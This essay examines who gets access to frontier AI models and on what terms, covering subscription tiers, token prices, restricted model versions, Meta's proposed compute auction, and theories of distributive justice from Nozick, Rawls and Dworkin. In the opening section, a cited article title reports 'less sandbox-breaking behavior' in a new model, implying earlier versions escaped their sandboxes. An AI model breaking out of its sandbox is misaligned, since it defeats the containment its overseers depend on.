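# Who should get the most capable AI, and whether bought access becomes political power

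## What privileged access to frontier AI is and how it is handed out now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems and decide who may use them, how soon and how much. In November 2026, for example, a person with a free account on Claude, the chatbot of the US developer Anthropic, can use it within a limit that resets every five hours and a separate weekly limit. Anthropic's stronger models, Opus and Fable, are not available on the free plan. A large firm with an enterprise contract gets both models. It can also have Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable that Anthropic does not offer to the general public, search its software for security holes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

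The firm in this example has privileged access, meaning it can use a frontier system earlier than others can, in a stronger version, with fewer restrictions or in larger amounts. The firm gains capability, which is whatever the AI system can do for its user.

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Training a model and running it for users both take a great deal of compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Developers measure use in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper about 125,000. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and let customers send requests over the internet. Other developers publish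 the weights of some models, a practice called open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run those models without the developer's permission.

Many customers now mostly give a model a goal rather than chat with it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps on a user's behalf, for instance by reading files, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. One instruction to an agent can use far more tokens than an evening of conversation.

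### Five kinds of privilege

A user can be better placed than others in at least five ways, and having one of them does not guarantee the rest.

One form of privileged access is earlier use. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only a handful of organisations could use it. The first public model of the same class, Fable 5, came less than three months later, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI gave chosen customers a much shorter head start. Its GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying subscribers were due to get it within days, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). The value of a lead depends on the use, since a few days matter little to someone drafting letters but a great deal to someone repairing a security hole before attackers have the same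 tool.

The privilege that most paying customers buy is a stronger model. OpenAI tells subscribers that ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, includes unlimited everyday text chats but not GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's stronger models.

Some users also face fewer restrictions on the same model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has automatic filters that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Help Net Security reports that when a filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Two biologists can therefore ask the same question and get answers from models of different strength if one uses Fable and the other is approved to use Mythos.

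Customers can also pay for more use. Anthropic's most expensive personal plan allows ten times as much use each week as its cheapest paid plan, and companies that pay by the token can use far more than either plan allows.

No ordinary customer controls the model itself. Whoever holds the weights can lift the restrictions, retrain the model, run as many copies as the available chips allow and cut other users off. Anthropic's own scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their protein design work roughly tenfold, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. About 200 partner organisations outside the company had trusted access at the time.

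### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between users of AI agents along three dimensions. It focuses on agents because an agent acts as a delegate, and a person with many agents is more like an employer than the owner of a good tool.

Availability, meaning whether someone can use even a single agent, has two layers. An agent is structurally available if a provider offers it, the law permits it and the infrastructure to run it exists. It is accessible if the person can also afford it, understand it and use it in a language they know. Mythos 5.2 is structurally unavailable to a private individual. A $20 subscription is structurally available to almost any American adult, but inaccessible to one who cannot spare $20. The paper adds that a working agent requires more than access to a model, since it also needs surrounding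 software and some expertise to set up.

Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, use of tools and disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service). Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and the use of tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can only give advice, not act in the world. Anthropic's plans differ in the tools they include. The free plan has web search but lacks the programming agent Claude Code, the agent that works inside a web browser and the option to schedule tasks.

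Quantity is the number of agents a user can set to work. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reported that an Anthropic engineer assigned Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days. This was a demonstration by the model's developer, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would get from a thousand agents. According to the research that Sharp and colleagues draw on, several limited agents can outperform a single more advanced one, particularly if they differ in their models, tools or assigned roles, but similar agents produce overlapping work, and the gains from adding more can fall off sharply.

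This scheme has no separate dimension for control of the model. The authors treat control as one of the forces behind inequality, and they doubt that open weights would solve the problem. Publishing the weights removes the need for permission, but users are then limited by compute, engineering capacity and expertise, and richer users have more of all three. Customers who reach a model over the internet avoid those costs but depend on the provider, often with little say over updates.

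### Why access is scarce

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy. One more user of a word processor takes nothing away from the others, so the firm that wrote it has every reason to sell to anyone who will pay. A model's weights are just as easy to copy, but running the model takes chip time for every token, and a data centre has a limited number of chips. When all of them are busy, one customer's tokens displace another's.

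The terms of sale are consistent with a shortage. Anthropic gives priority at busy times to business customers and its more expensive personal plans, and it halves the price of large jobs that can wait. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan for a while in 2026. When it reopened the plan, it cut the allowance for agent work from 20 times that of the $20 plan to 10 times, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT now has a $500 monthly plan with 8x faster computing*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the cut to the growing efficiency of the company's models, which weakens the cut as evidence of a shortage.

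Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off*, an AI policy essay he wrote after the announcement of Mythos Preview, that compute is one of three constraints that will make access to frontier AI scarce and selective. He calls providing access a zero-sum game. He accepts that computing gets cheaper every year for any fixed level of capability. But someone who competes with business rivals or defends a network against attackers needs the best current model, and he holds that the best has grown steadily more expensive. If so, the tokens will go to those who can afford them or turn them into revenue most effectively.

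Security is his second constraint. A developer whose new model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons has reason to release it in stages, first to defenders and then to trusted customers. Developers also fear theft of the weights and, above all, distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs. Leicht points to reports that distillation partly explains the success of developers six to nine months behind the frontier. A company cannot easily earn back its research costs if competitors catch up that fast, so he expects stricter identity checks and narrower default access even for harmless customers.

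The last item on the list is US government involvement. Security agencies might want to see a new model first, either to fix the security holes it can find or to exploit them. Leicht thinks that once officials have a formal say over releases, they will eventually use it as leverage in trade and other disputes, and that they may give American firms first claim on American tokens.

In the future he describes, security agencies get a new model first, followed by trusted defenders and then firms that pass the checks. Everyone else gets access some months later, in small amounts and through ready-made products. By then the next model is going through the same sequence. He thinks more data centres and better defences could still avert this. Otherwise he foresees "the end of the Andy Warhol era of AI access", meaning that rich and poor would no longer use the same AI. The phrase alludes to Warhol's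 remark that the richest Americans drink the same Coca-Cola as the poorest.

### What access costs

For personal subscriptions, they have already stopped doing so. The table lists monthly US prices in autumn 2026. The contents of the Claude plans come from Anthropic's comparison of them, and the dollar amounts come from Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). For ChatGPT, the Go and Plus prices come from OpenAI's announcement of the Go plan, and the rest comes from its page on the Pro tiers.

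| Plan | Price per month | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet and Haiku, up to a five-hour and a weekly limit |
| Claude Pro | $20 ($17 if paid yearly) | Adds Opus and Claude Code; Fable at extra cost |
| Claude Max | $100 | Five times Pro's use; Fable for up to half of the weekly limit; priority at busy times |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Ten times Pro's weekly use; no five-hour limit for verified accounts |
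| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Lower limits than Go on images, files and data analysis |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Unlimited everyday text chats |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Aimed at work that needs deeper reasoning |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | More use at each step; the "Ultrafast" speed only at $500 |

Anthropic's paid plans charge a nearly flat rate for weekly use, about $20 for each multiple of the Pro allowance. But only plans starting at $100 include Fable and put subscribers at the front of the queue. OpenAI has similarly tied speed to the subscription tier. At launch, a subscriber on the $200 plan could not unlock Ultrafast by buying extra credits.

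Firms and programmers mostly pay by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model, the company's most capable, at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and as little as $0.10 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5, its model for simple tasks in bulk. A research paper of 125,000 tokens costs a dollar to input to Fable and about six cents to input to Haiku, which has a higher rate for long prompts. Customers can pay twice the standard price to run Fable up to two and a half times as fast. Large customers can negotiate higher limits and may get volume discounts, so the biggest buyers can pay the least per token.

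These sums are small for one agent but add up when many run at once. Anthropic's worked example puts an hour of coding by an agent on Opus 5.5 at $0.58. At that rate, a thousand agents running day and night for eight days would cost about $110,000, and nearly twice that on Fable. Few households could pay this, but it would be a minor expense for a large company.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, although Leicht had expected a successor to Mythos to cost more. Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper again. Price per token is an imperfect guide to the cost of a whole task, and developers may be selling below cost to win customers, but on this evidence people who want a modest amount of frontier AI are not being priced out. Leicht's forecast that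 access would be selective has held up better. The public now has a Mythos-class model with the most sensitive abilities filtered out, and a smaller group has the same model without those filters.

Price, vetting and government orders determine who gets which level of access. Price excludes those who cannot pay, whether the developer sets a rate, as in the plans above, or takes bids, as in an auction Meta has planned. Vetting excludes those the developer has not approved. Anthropic reserves direct use of Mythos for organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, although it charges them no more per token than it charges for Fable. A government order can override both price and vetting. In June 2026, the US government had Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Newsroom* then announced that the model would return worldwide on 1 July.

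A large enough contract also lets a customer skip part of the vetting. Enterprise customers may use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product without having passed the cybersecurity verification.

When there is too little frontier AI for everyone and some uses are dangerous, access could go to those who pay most, to those whom a developer or a government trusts, or to everybody in fair shares. Whether the holders may turn that access into political power is a separate question. A manufacturer that buys the best model to design better engines is using it as firms have always used good equipment. The same manufacturer could set its agents to flood a public consultation or run a campaign of personalised propaganda, two of the political uses that Sharp and colleagues have in mind. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the purchase may still think that a democracy should forbid such uses.

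## The case for selling access to those who pay most

Most goods in a market economy go to whoever will pay for them, and sellers such as steel mills don't have to justify selling to the highest bidder. Anyone who wants developers to treat frontier AI differently has to explain why. Four independent arguments support leaving access to the market.

According to the efficiency argument, chip time is scarce, and customers know better than any official what an hour of an agent's work is worth to them. They will buy the hour only if it is worth more to them than its price, so selling compute at a market price directs it to its most valuable uses.

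The ownership argument is based on rights. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received freely from someone entitled to it. On this view, a developer that built its model with justly acquired resources owns the model and may sell access to it on any terms a buyer accepts.

According to the revenue argument, somebody has to pay for training runs and data centres, and the buyers who want access most can contribute most. Investors can also see from high prices that more capacity would earn a profit. Selling to the highest bidders now therefore gives everyone better models and more compute later.

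The impartiality argument is that selling access limits favouritism, because a price does not depend on who the buyer is. Milton Friedman pointed out in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that people who buy bread do not know whether a Communist or a Republican grew the wheat. A seller who takes anyone's money need not ask about a customer's politics or friends, whereas someone who picks the recipients can favour allies.

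### Meta's planned auction

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, relied on the efficiency argument when he proposed an auction for AI compute in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026. He promised free versions of the company's AI for billions of people, while customers who want more compute would pay for it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He claimed that the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct compute to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". He expects compute to remain finite however intelligent AI becomes, so each use will mean forgoing the best alternative use.

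As PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) noted, the essay does not specify the auction's parameters. Its promise of one low price for everybody suggests a uniform-price auction, a standard way to sell many identical units. Suppose Meta has three hours of agent time to sell, and five customers who want an hour each bid $9, $7, $5, $4 and $2. The three highest bidders win, and each pays $4, the highest losing bid. This is the lowest price that balances supply and demand, because at any lower price at least four customers would want the three hours. No customer gains by bidding less than the hour is worth to them, because a winner's own bid does not affect the price. A dynamic version would repeat the calculation as demand changes, so an hour in the middle of the night might cost very little.

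A large buyer can gain by bidding for less than it wants. Suppose the $9 and $5 bids came from one firm that wants two hours. If it bids honestly, it pays $8 for agent time it values at $14, a gain of $6. If it withdraws its $5 bid, the hours go to the bidders at $9, $7 and $4, and the price falls from $4 to $2 an hour. The firm then gains $7 from a single hour, and the hour it gave up goes to someone who values it less. Economists call this demand reduction, and it would matter in a market where a few companies buy much of the capacity.

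Meta's first paid AI plans, launched in September 2026 as Meta One, have fixed prices of $7.99 and $19.99 a month and raise the limits on the more demanding AI features, according to Tom's Guide's *I bought Instagram's new Meta One subscription*. In October, Zuckerberg said Meta's new agent, Muse, should stay free for most people, with subscriptions for heavy users and customers who want the most advanced models, as The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reported. So the free version that billions of people may get would not always be the best one.

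In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly argues that auctions serve whoever pays the clearing price, and he rejects the claim that they serve what people collectively value. If AI remains scarce enough to auction, he argues, the wealthy will get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there will be nothing left to auction. This is a little too simple, because compute could be plentiful for someone planning dinner and scarce for a firm that wants a thousand agents at once. But that difference supports his larger complaint that Zuckerberg uses "access" to mean both a free assistant that plans recipes and the compute needed to discover drugs or run a company.

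An auction also leaves Meta to decide beforehand how to divide its compute between its own projects, free users and paying customers. Zuckerberg wants the significant majority of compute to serve people's individual goals, with enough set aside for AI systems that improve themselves. In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) objects that the technology companies would make this choice themselves. She would require them to disclose how much compute they control, who gets it (including the companies themselves) and on what terms. She also proposes requiring them to serve customers without discrimination, as US law has long required of networks and utilities, and providing public compute that no company controls.

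### What a bid measures

Economists often call an auction efficient if the good goes to the person willing to pay the most. But willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as how much they would benefit.

Assume that a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of their wealth. This common assumption implies that an extra dollar matters a hundred times more to someone with a hundredth of the wealth. Let access to a frontier model add a benefit b to well-being. The most that a person with wealth w would pay is the price p at which buying leaves them exactly as well off as before:

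ln(w − p) + b = ln(w), which gives p = w(1 − e^(−b))

Suppose a bookkeeper has $20,000 and her b is 0.05, which is about as good as a 5% increase in her wealth. She would bid up to about $975. An investor has $2,000,000 and his b is 0.001, about as good as a 0.1% increase in his wealth. He would bid up to about $1,999, so he wins even though he benefits only a fiftieth as much. For small benefits the formula is close to w × b, so the auction in effect multiplies each person's benefit by their wealth. The investor would still win if he benefited only about a hundredth as much as the bookkeeper.

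Some economists would object that nobody can compare the well-being of two people. They would call an allocation efficient if no further trade could make both people better off. The investor's win meets that standard, because if the bookkeeper had the access instead, she would sell it for anything above about $1,025, and he would be willing to pay her $1,500. But in that case she would have the $1,500, whereas in Meta's auction he pays Meta and she gets neither the access nor the money. Zuckerberg's claim about what people collectively find most valuable is therefore true only if a rich person's wishes count for more than a poor person's.

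A better reply is that many large bidders will be firms, and a firm's bid may reflect what its customers gain. Suppose a company sells a tutoring app to 3,000 families, each of whom would pay a dollar more for lessons from a stronger model. The company can bid up to $3,000 and beat the investor, which none of the families could have done alone. So people with little money can benefit from compute they never bid for.

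The reply works best for cheap products with many customers. It is weaker when the customers are poor and need something expensive, because a firm can bid only what it expects them to pay. A company with a cosmetic for rich people may outbid one with a treatment for a disease of the poor. Research whose benefits nobody can charge for has the same disadvantage.

Firms also bid for gains that come at someone else's expense. A company might spend $1 million on agents to win a $10 million lawsuit, and its opponent might have to spend as much to keep up. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg argues that courts would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, and fairer than today if everyone did. PPC Land pointed out that he skips the case in between, where everyone has some access but some people have much more. An auction for extra compute could produce that case. Daly adds that giving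 both sides such lawyers may only make lawsuits more expensive, since each side could generate endless motions and demands for documents.

### When rationing does better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with equal rations in a 1977 paper, *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* In his model, people differ both in how much they need a good and in how much a dollar matters to them. Under a market price, needier people buy more, but so do richer people. Equal rations remove the effect of wealth but give the neediest person no more than anyone else. The better method therefore depends on whether people differ more in need or in wealth.

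A person's demand in the model can be written as

x = A − Bλp + ε

where p is the price, A and B are constants, ε is how far the person's need lies above or below the average, and λ is how much a dollar matters to them, with an average of 1. The ideal allocation gives each person the average amount plus ε. A market price misses this ideal by Bp(1 − λ), and equal rations miss it by ε. If large errors count for more than small ones, so that the measure is the average squared error, the price does better when the variance of ε is greater than B²p² times the variance of λ.

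For illustration, suppose people would use an average of 16 hours of agent time a week if it were free, and the market price reduces this to 10, so Bp is 6. Suppose needs have a standard deviation of 4 hours, which is the typical error under equal rations. If λ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error under the price is 3 hours, so the price does better. If wealth is less equal and the standard deviation of λ rises to 0.8, the error under the price rises to 4.8 hours, and equal rations do better.

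People's needs for AI vary widely. A biologist screening drug candidates might make good use of a thousand agents, while many people have no use for more than one. This favours selling large-scale use over rationing it, though rationing could still be better if wealth is very unequal. Rationing is more promising for basic uses, such as help with a tax form or a letter from a hospital, because people's needs for these are more alike.

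A seller can also combine the two methods. Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution through Markets*, asked how a market designer who cannot see who is poor should do this. The designer can still learn something from what people choose, since money probably matters relatively little to a buyer who pays extra for guaranteed delivery. If buyers differ little in how much money matters to them, a single price without rationing is best for them. If they differ a lot, it can be better to offer the good at a high price with guaranteed delivery and at a low price with limited supply. Rationing at the low price sends some of the good to people who value it less than others do, but the gain to poorer buyers can outweigh the loss.

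Subscription plans for AI look a little like this, with priority for people who pay more and a limited allowance for everyone else. But in the model by Dworczak and his co-authors, the designer can return the surplus to participants as cash payments, aimed at the side of the market where money matters more. An AI developer keeps its revenue, as Meta did in the example of the bookkeeper and the investor, so the model does not justify existing plans.

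### An auction with equal purchasing power

In *What is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island rich in resources. They hold an auction for everything on the island, bidding with clamshells that nobody values for their own sake. The bookkeeper could not object to this auction on grounds of wealth, because everyone starts with the same number of shells. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. At the end, no one prefers another person's bundle to their own, since they could have bought that bundle with their own shells. The division therefore passes what Dworkin calls the envy test.

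A price on the island measures how much other people, with equal means, want what the buyer is taking. If the bookkeeper and the investor had the same wealth, her bid would be nearly 49 times his, whatever that wealth was. Zuckerberg's description of an auction is nearly true under these conditions. Dworkin therefore gives markets a central place in a theory of equality, but he thinks the equal start is what makes their results fair. He also adds an imaginary insurance scheme, because people with the same number of shells may still have very different disabilities and luck, for which he thinks they should be compensated.

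A government could hold an auction of this kind even where wealth is unequal, by giving everyone the same number of credits that buy only compute and letting people bid with them. Canice Prendergast's *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) describes a related system that Feeding America, a US network of food banks, has used since 2005. Its members bid for donated food in an internal currency, and food banks that serve more poor people receive more of that currency. If people could sell compute credits for dollars, the rich might still end up with most of the compute, but the sellers would at least receive the money. Whether everyone is owed such a share is a separate question of fairness.

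### What a socially minded firm should charge

An auction sets the price of the compute on sale, but the seller decides how much to offer. A firm with few competitors can increase its profit by offering less. In *Price of Intelligence* (2025), the economists Nils Lehr, of the International Monetary Fund, and Pascual Restrepo, of Yale, asked how a firm should price AI if it cares about social welfare as well as profit. Restrepo is also a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

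They start from Lerner's rule, the standard formula for the price that maximises a firm's profit:

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

Here P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The symbol ε now stands for the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If one more hour of an agent's work costs the firm $10 to supply and ε is 3, the most profitable price is $15.

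Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that reflects the firm's motives:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

A firm that cares only about profit has an M of 1. Concern for total welfare lowers M, because a cheaper model reaches more users. Concern for the poor raises M if the AI competes with poor workers and lowers it if the AI competes with rich ones. Wanting to avoid disrupting wages always raises M. A firm that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy, and has no other social aims, has an M of 0.5 and charges $12 for the hour that a profit-maximising firm would sell for $15.

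The authors then calculated prices for 525 US occupations, assuming that a firm has an AI that can do each job at half the cost of a human. A firm that cares only about profit initially charges about 32% more than its marginal cost. A firm that also values total welfare charges about 15% more than marginal cost. Concern for the poor barely changes the 15% markup, adding 0.1 percentage points for the lowest-paid jobs and subtracting about one point for the highest-paid. This is partly because low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. The average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no wages to lose.

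Protecting wages has a larger effect. A firm that combines all these aims starts with a markup of 33% on AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% on AI that replaces high-paid workers. Both markups converge on 20% as workers move to other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI firm with market power generally does the most good by not exploiting that power, except perhaps in the very short run.

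This is a good argument for low prices, but it doesn't show that the highest bidder benefits most. The model assumes that a household's wealth doesn't affect how much it will pay for a given benefit, so the investor and the bookkeeper would bid the same amount for the same benefit. The distributional term in the formula accounts for whose wages AI reduces, not who can afford to use it. The model also assumes that the firm can get more compute at a constant cost, so it never has to ration a fixed stock of chips. The model is therefore more useful for deciding how much capacity a firm should eventually supply than for deciding who should get access when capacity is scarce.

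### The arguments that survive unequal wealth

High bids are good evidence of large benefits when bidders have similar means, and bids from firms with many customers can be too. But they are not good evidence when people's means differ greatly, so the efficiency argument fails in its morally appealing form, which claims that selling to the highest bidders gives access to those who would benefit most.

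The ownership argument is unaffected, because Nozick denies that justice requires any particular distribution of wealth. In his best-known example, a million people each freely pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick asks who could complain if the spectators were entitled to the money they spent. He also describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thinks the researcher is within his rights because his use of the materials doesn't leave others worse off. An AI developer could make the same argument about its model.

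Nozick does not think, however, that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may charge whatever he likes. Chips are more like the water than like the researcher's materials if a few companies buy most of the supply, and Goodman cites reports that a handful of companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. The argument also requires that the developer acquired its training data justly. Zuckerberg writes in the Meta essay that all AI models are derived from human knowledge, and he defends a right to learn from anything one can observe. Writers and artists who never agreed to the use of their work may disagree. Even if the developer's ownership is legitimate, it permits a sale to the highest bidder but does not require one. The developer has the same right to give access away or reserve it for friends, so the ownership argument does not rule out favouritism.

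The revenue argument also holds when wealth is unequal, and is even stronger. The investor's payment could help fund the data centre that later serves the bookkeeper. The sums are large. Meta (2026) reported capital expenditures of $34.91 billion for the third quarter alone and negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion. According to The Business Times, Muse's heavy computing needs are one reason Meta has not yet launched it worldwide. But most of Meta's revenue still comes from advertising, which shows that a company can pay for frontier AI without selling much access to it. The argument justifies charging some customers enough to cover the costs, and a developer can do that while keeping part of its capacity for people who pay little or nothing. A uniform-price auction is also not the obvious way to raise the most money. If the investor and the bookkeeper were the only two bidders for one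 place, the investor would pay $975, about half of what he was prepared to pay.

The impartiality argument still partly holds, because a price open to everyone protects customers whose views the developer dislikes, provided they can afford it. That protection weakens when large buyers negotiate private discounts or when the developer has to screen customers for dangerous uses. A lottery or equal rations would also ignore recipients' views and connections, and neither would exclude people for being poor. Impartiality is therefore a reason to prefer prices to the developer's discretion, but not to a lottery or equal rations.

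## What a fair share of a new technology would be

Equal rations and lotteries make sense only if everyone has some claim to frontier AI. Philosophers disagree about what people can claim when a society divides a valuable good. Some think everyone should have enough, some give priority to the worst off, and others want equal shares. John Rawls combined equal opportunity with a rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Nozick would reject all of these views because of his ownership argument.

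Suppose a country has to choose one of four policies. The table gives invented numbers for how much AI would improve the life of a typical poor, middle-income and rich person under each one.

| Policy | Poor | Middle | Rich | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 4 | 25 | 90 | 119 |
| Open sale plus a small free allowance | 12 | 20 | 60 | 92 |
| Large free allowance, paid for by heavy users | 16 | 18 | 40 | 74 |
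| Same allowance for all, nothing extra on sale | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The total is lowest under the last policy because developers with no heavy users to charge build fewer data centres. Someone who cares only about the total would choose open sale.

### Enough, priority or equality

Defenders of sufficiency say that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level doesn't matter. Harry Frankfurt's *On Inequality* (2015) makes this case about money. He argues that people who worry about equality measure their needs by what others have, when they should look at their own lives and ambitions. If 8 in the table counts as enough, every policy except open sale is acceptable, and the rich person's 60 is not unjust in itself.

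Sufficiency is the easiest of these standards for AI developers to meet, since several already offer free plans. But it is hard to say how much AI is enough. The British journalist James O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, writes that he pays for the $20 ChatGPT plan, still gets locked out for hours or even days, and cannot comfortably afford $100 a month. He admits that this is only an annoyance, but he worries that AI agents will become like smartphones, which people can now hardly do without. If employers and benefits offices start to assume that everyone has an agent, a plan that is generous today will no longer be enough.

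Under the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. There is no threshold, and the gap between rich and poor doesn't matter in itself. The view doesn't specify how much extra weight the poor should get. One simple way to set the weight is to multiply the three numbers in each row, which ranks the small allowance first at 14,400, followed by the large allowance at 11,520, open sale at 9,000 and identical shares at 1,000. With more weight on the poor, the large allowance would rank first, and with less, open sale would.

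Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to have less than others through no fault of their own. Only the last policy gives everyone the same, but it leaves all three people worse off than the large allowance does. This illustrates the levelling-down objection, which is that valuing equality can mean favouring a change that harms some people and helps nobody. Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so identical shares are better in one respect and worse overall. Critics doubt that a change can be better in any respect if it benefits no one.

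### Rawls's two tests

Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It selects the large allowance, because 16 is the highest number in the poor person's column. Rawls applied the principle to a society's main institutions and to people's overall shares of income, wealth and what he called the social bases of self-respect, not to one product at a time. A society could therefore satisfy it with very unequal access to AI if taxes and benefits made up the difference.

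Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that redistributing money afterwards is not enough, because the design of a technology affects how much inequality arises. Some of the harm is also to people's self-respect, which money may not restore. He thinks an AI system in a major institution should leave the worst off at least as well off as any other design would. Leaving them slightly better off than before is not enough.

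Rawls also requires fair equality of opportunity, meaning that people with similar ability should have roughly equal prospects, whatever class they were born into. He gives this precedence over the difference principle. Suppose two equally able graduates apply for the same job, and one has a team of AI agents to research the firm, rehearse the interview and polish her work samples because her parents pay for it. Rawls would object even if selling such help made the poor richer on average, because who gets the job would depend on her parents' money.

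Gabriel's examples are AI systems that courts, welfare offices and lenders use to make decisions about people. He argues that principles of justice apply to these systems because they profoundly affect people's lives and influence whether inequality builds up over time until the poor have to accept whatever the rich offer. The same reasons would apply to access to a general-purpose model if people needed it to find work or defend their rights, but clearly not if they only used it for recipe suggestions. Gabriel calls the case for extending the principles beyond major institutions somewhat inconclusive, so his essay supports a claim to AI for particular purposes better than a claim to AI in general.

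### Why not just give people money?

Democracies already distribute some things equally and others very unequally. Arthur Okun's *Equality and Efficiency* (1975) observes that Americans have equal political rights and the same right to help from the fire department, but live in an economy where the winners can "feed their pets better than the losers can feed their children".

In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), the economist James Tobin used the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that certain goods should be shared more equally than income. Someone with this view may not mind that a banker earns fifty times as much as a cleaner, but still want both to have adequate food, housing and medical care. The question is whether AI is one of these goods or a luxury, like a yacht, that can be left to those who can afford it.

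Economists have traditionally replied that cash serves the poor better. A family with an extra $20 can buy an AI subscription, or shoes if it needs shoes more. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari 2008) gives a numerical example. A poor household has an income of $100 and would split any budget evenly between a particular good and everything else. If the government gives it $125 in cash, it spends $112.50 on each. If the government instead gives it $125 worth of the good, it has $100 to spend on everything else. By its own standards, the household is slightly worse off than with the cash, as though it had received about $1.40 less.

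The loss is that small only because the household would have bought nearly as much of the good anyway. A pensioner who would spend $2 a month on AI gains little from a $20 subscription and might much prefer the cash. A household that already spends more than $20 a month on AI does equally well with either, since it can use the subscription and save its own money.

Aid in kind has other justifications. Taxpayers may care whether poor people get medical care but not whether they get televisions. Parents might not spend cash aid on their children's education. Currie and Gahvari conclude that motives like these are the leading explanation for such programmes. Tobin wanted to combine cash payments to the poor with equal shares of essential goods outside the market, as Robert Dimand explains in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (2003).

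Cash also works poorly when supply is fixed. If ten households compete for the four hours of agent time available, giving each household another $20 adds no hours, and much of the money may go to the seller through a higher price. This was a standard reason for rationing food in wartime. The same reasoning applies to AI when data centres are full, but it weakens as developers build more.

Matt Bruenig (2013), in *A way to think about in-kind benefits and cash transfers*, asks whether it would still be right to levy a second tax to provide a good if the government had already taxed and paid people until everyone's income was just. If not, the real complaint is about income, and the remedy is cash. Free AI for everyday convenience fails the test, since people with a just income can decide for themselves whether to buy it. AI for schoolchildren might pass, because they don't control the family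 budget, and so might AI that people need to take part in society as equals.

### Exclusion and domination

In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan, the lawyer Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane explain why taking part matters. They ask when it is unjust that a powerful innovation reaches only some people. Without trying to settle which theory of justice is correct, they start with extreme deprivation, such as hunger or preventable disease, which most theories condemn. They then argue that slow diffusion can cause two other injustices.

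One of these is exclusion. They imagine that most people take drugs or have treatments that improve their thinking and communication so much that a new, very productive kind of cooperation becomes possible. Anyone without the enhancement could no longer take part competently and would in effect be newly disabled. US law requires ramps at courthouses because people in wheelchairs have a right to enter them, even if they are rich and comfortable. They think people shut out because they lack the enhancement would have a similar complaint.

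Agents could exclude people in the same way. If suppliers deal only with firms whose agents can negotiate around the clock, a shopkeeper without one loses those suppliers even if her goods are as good as ever. But a fairly basic agent might be enough for her to deal with them again. Exclusion is therefore a good argument for a minimum level of access and a weaker one for equal access.

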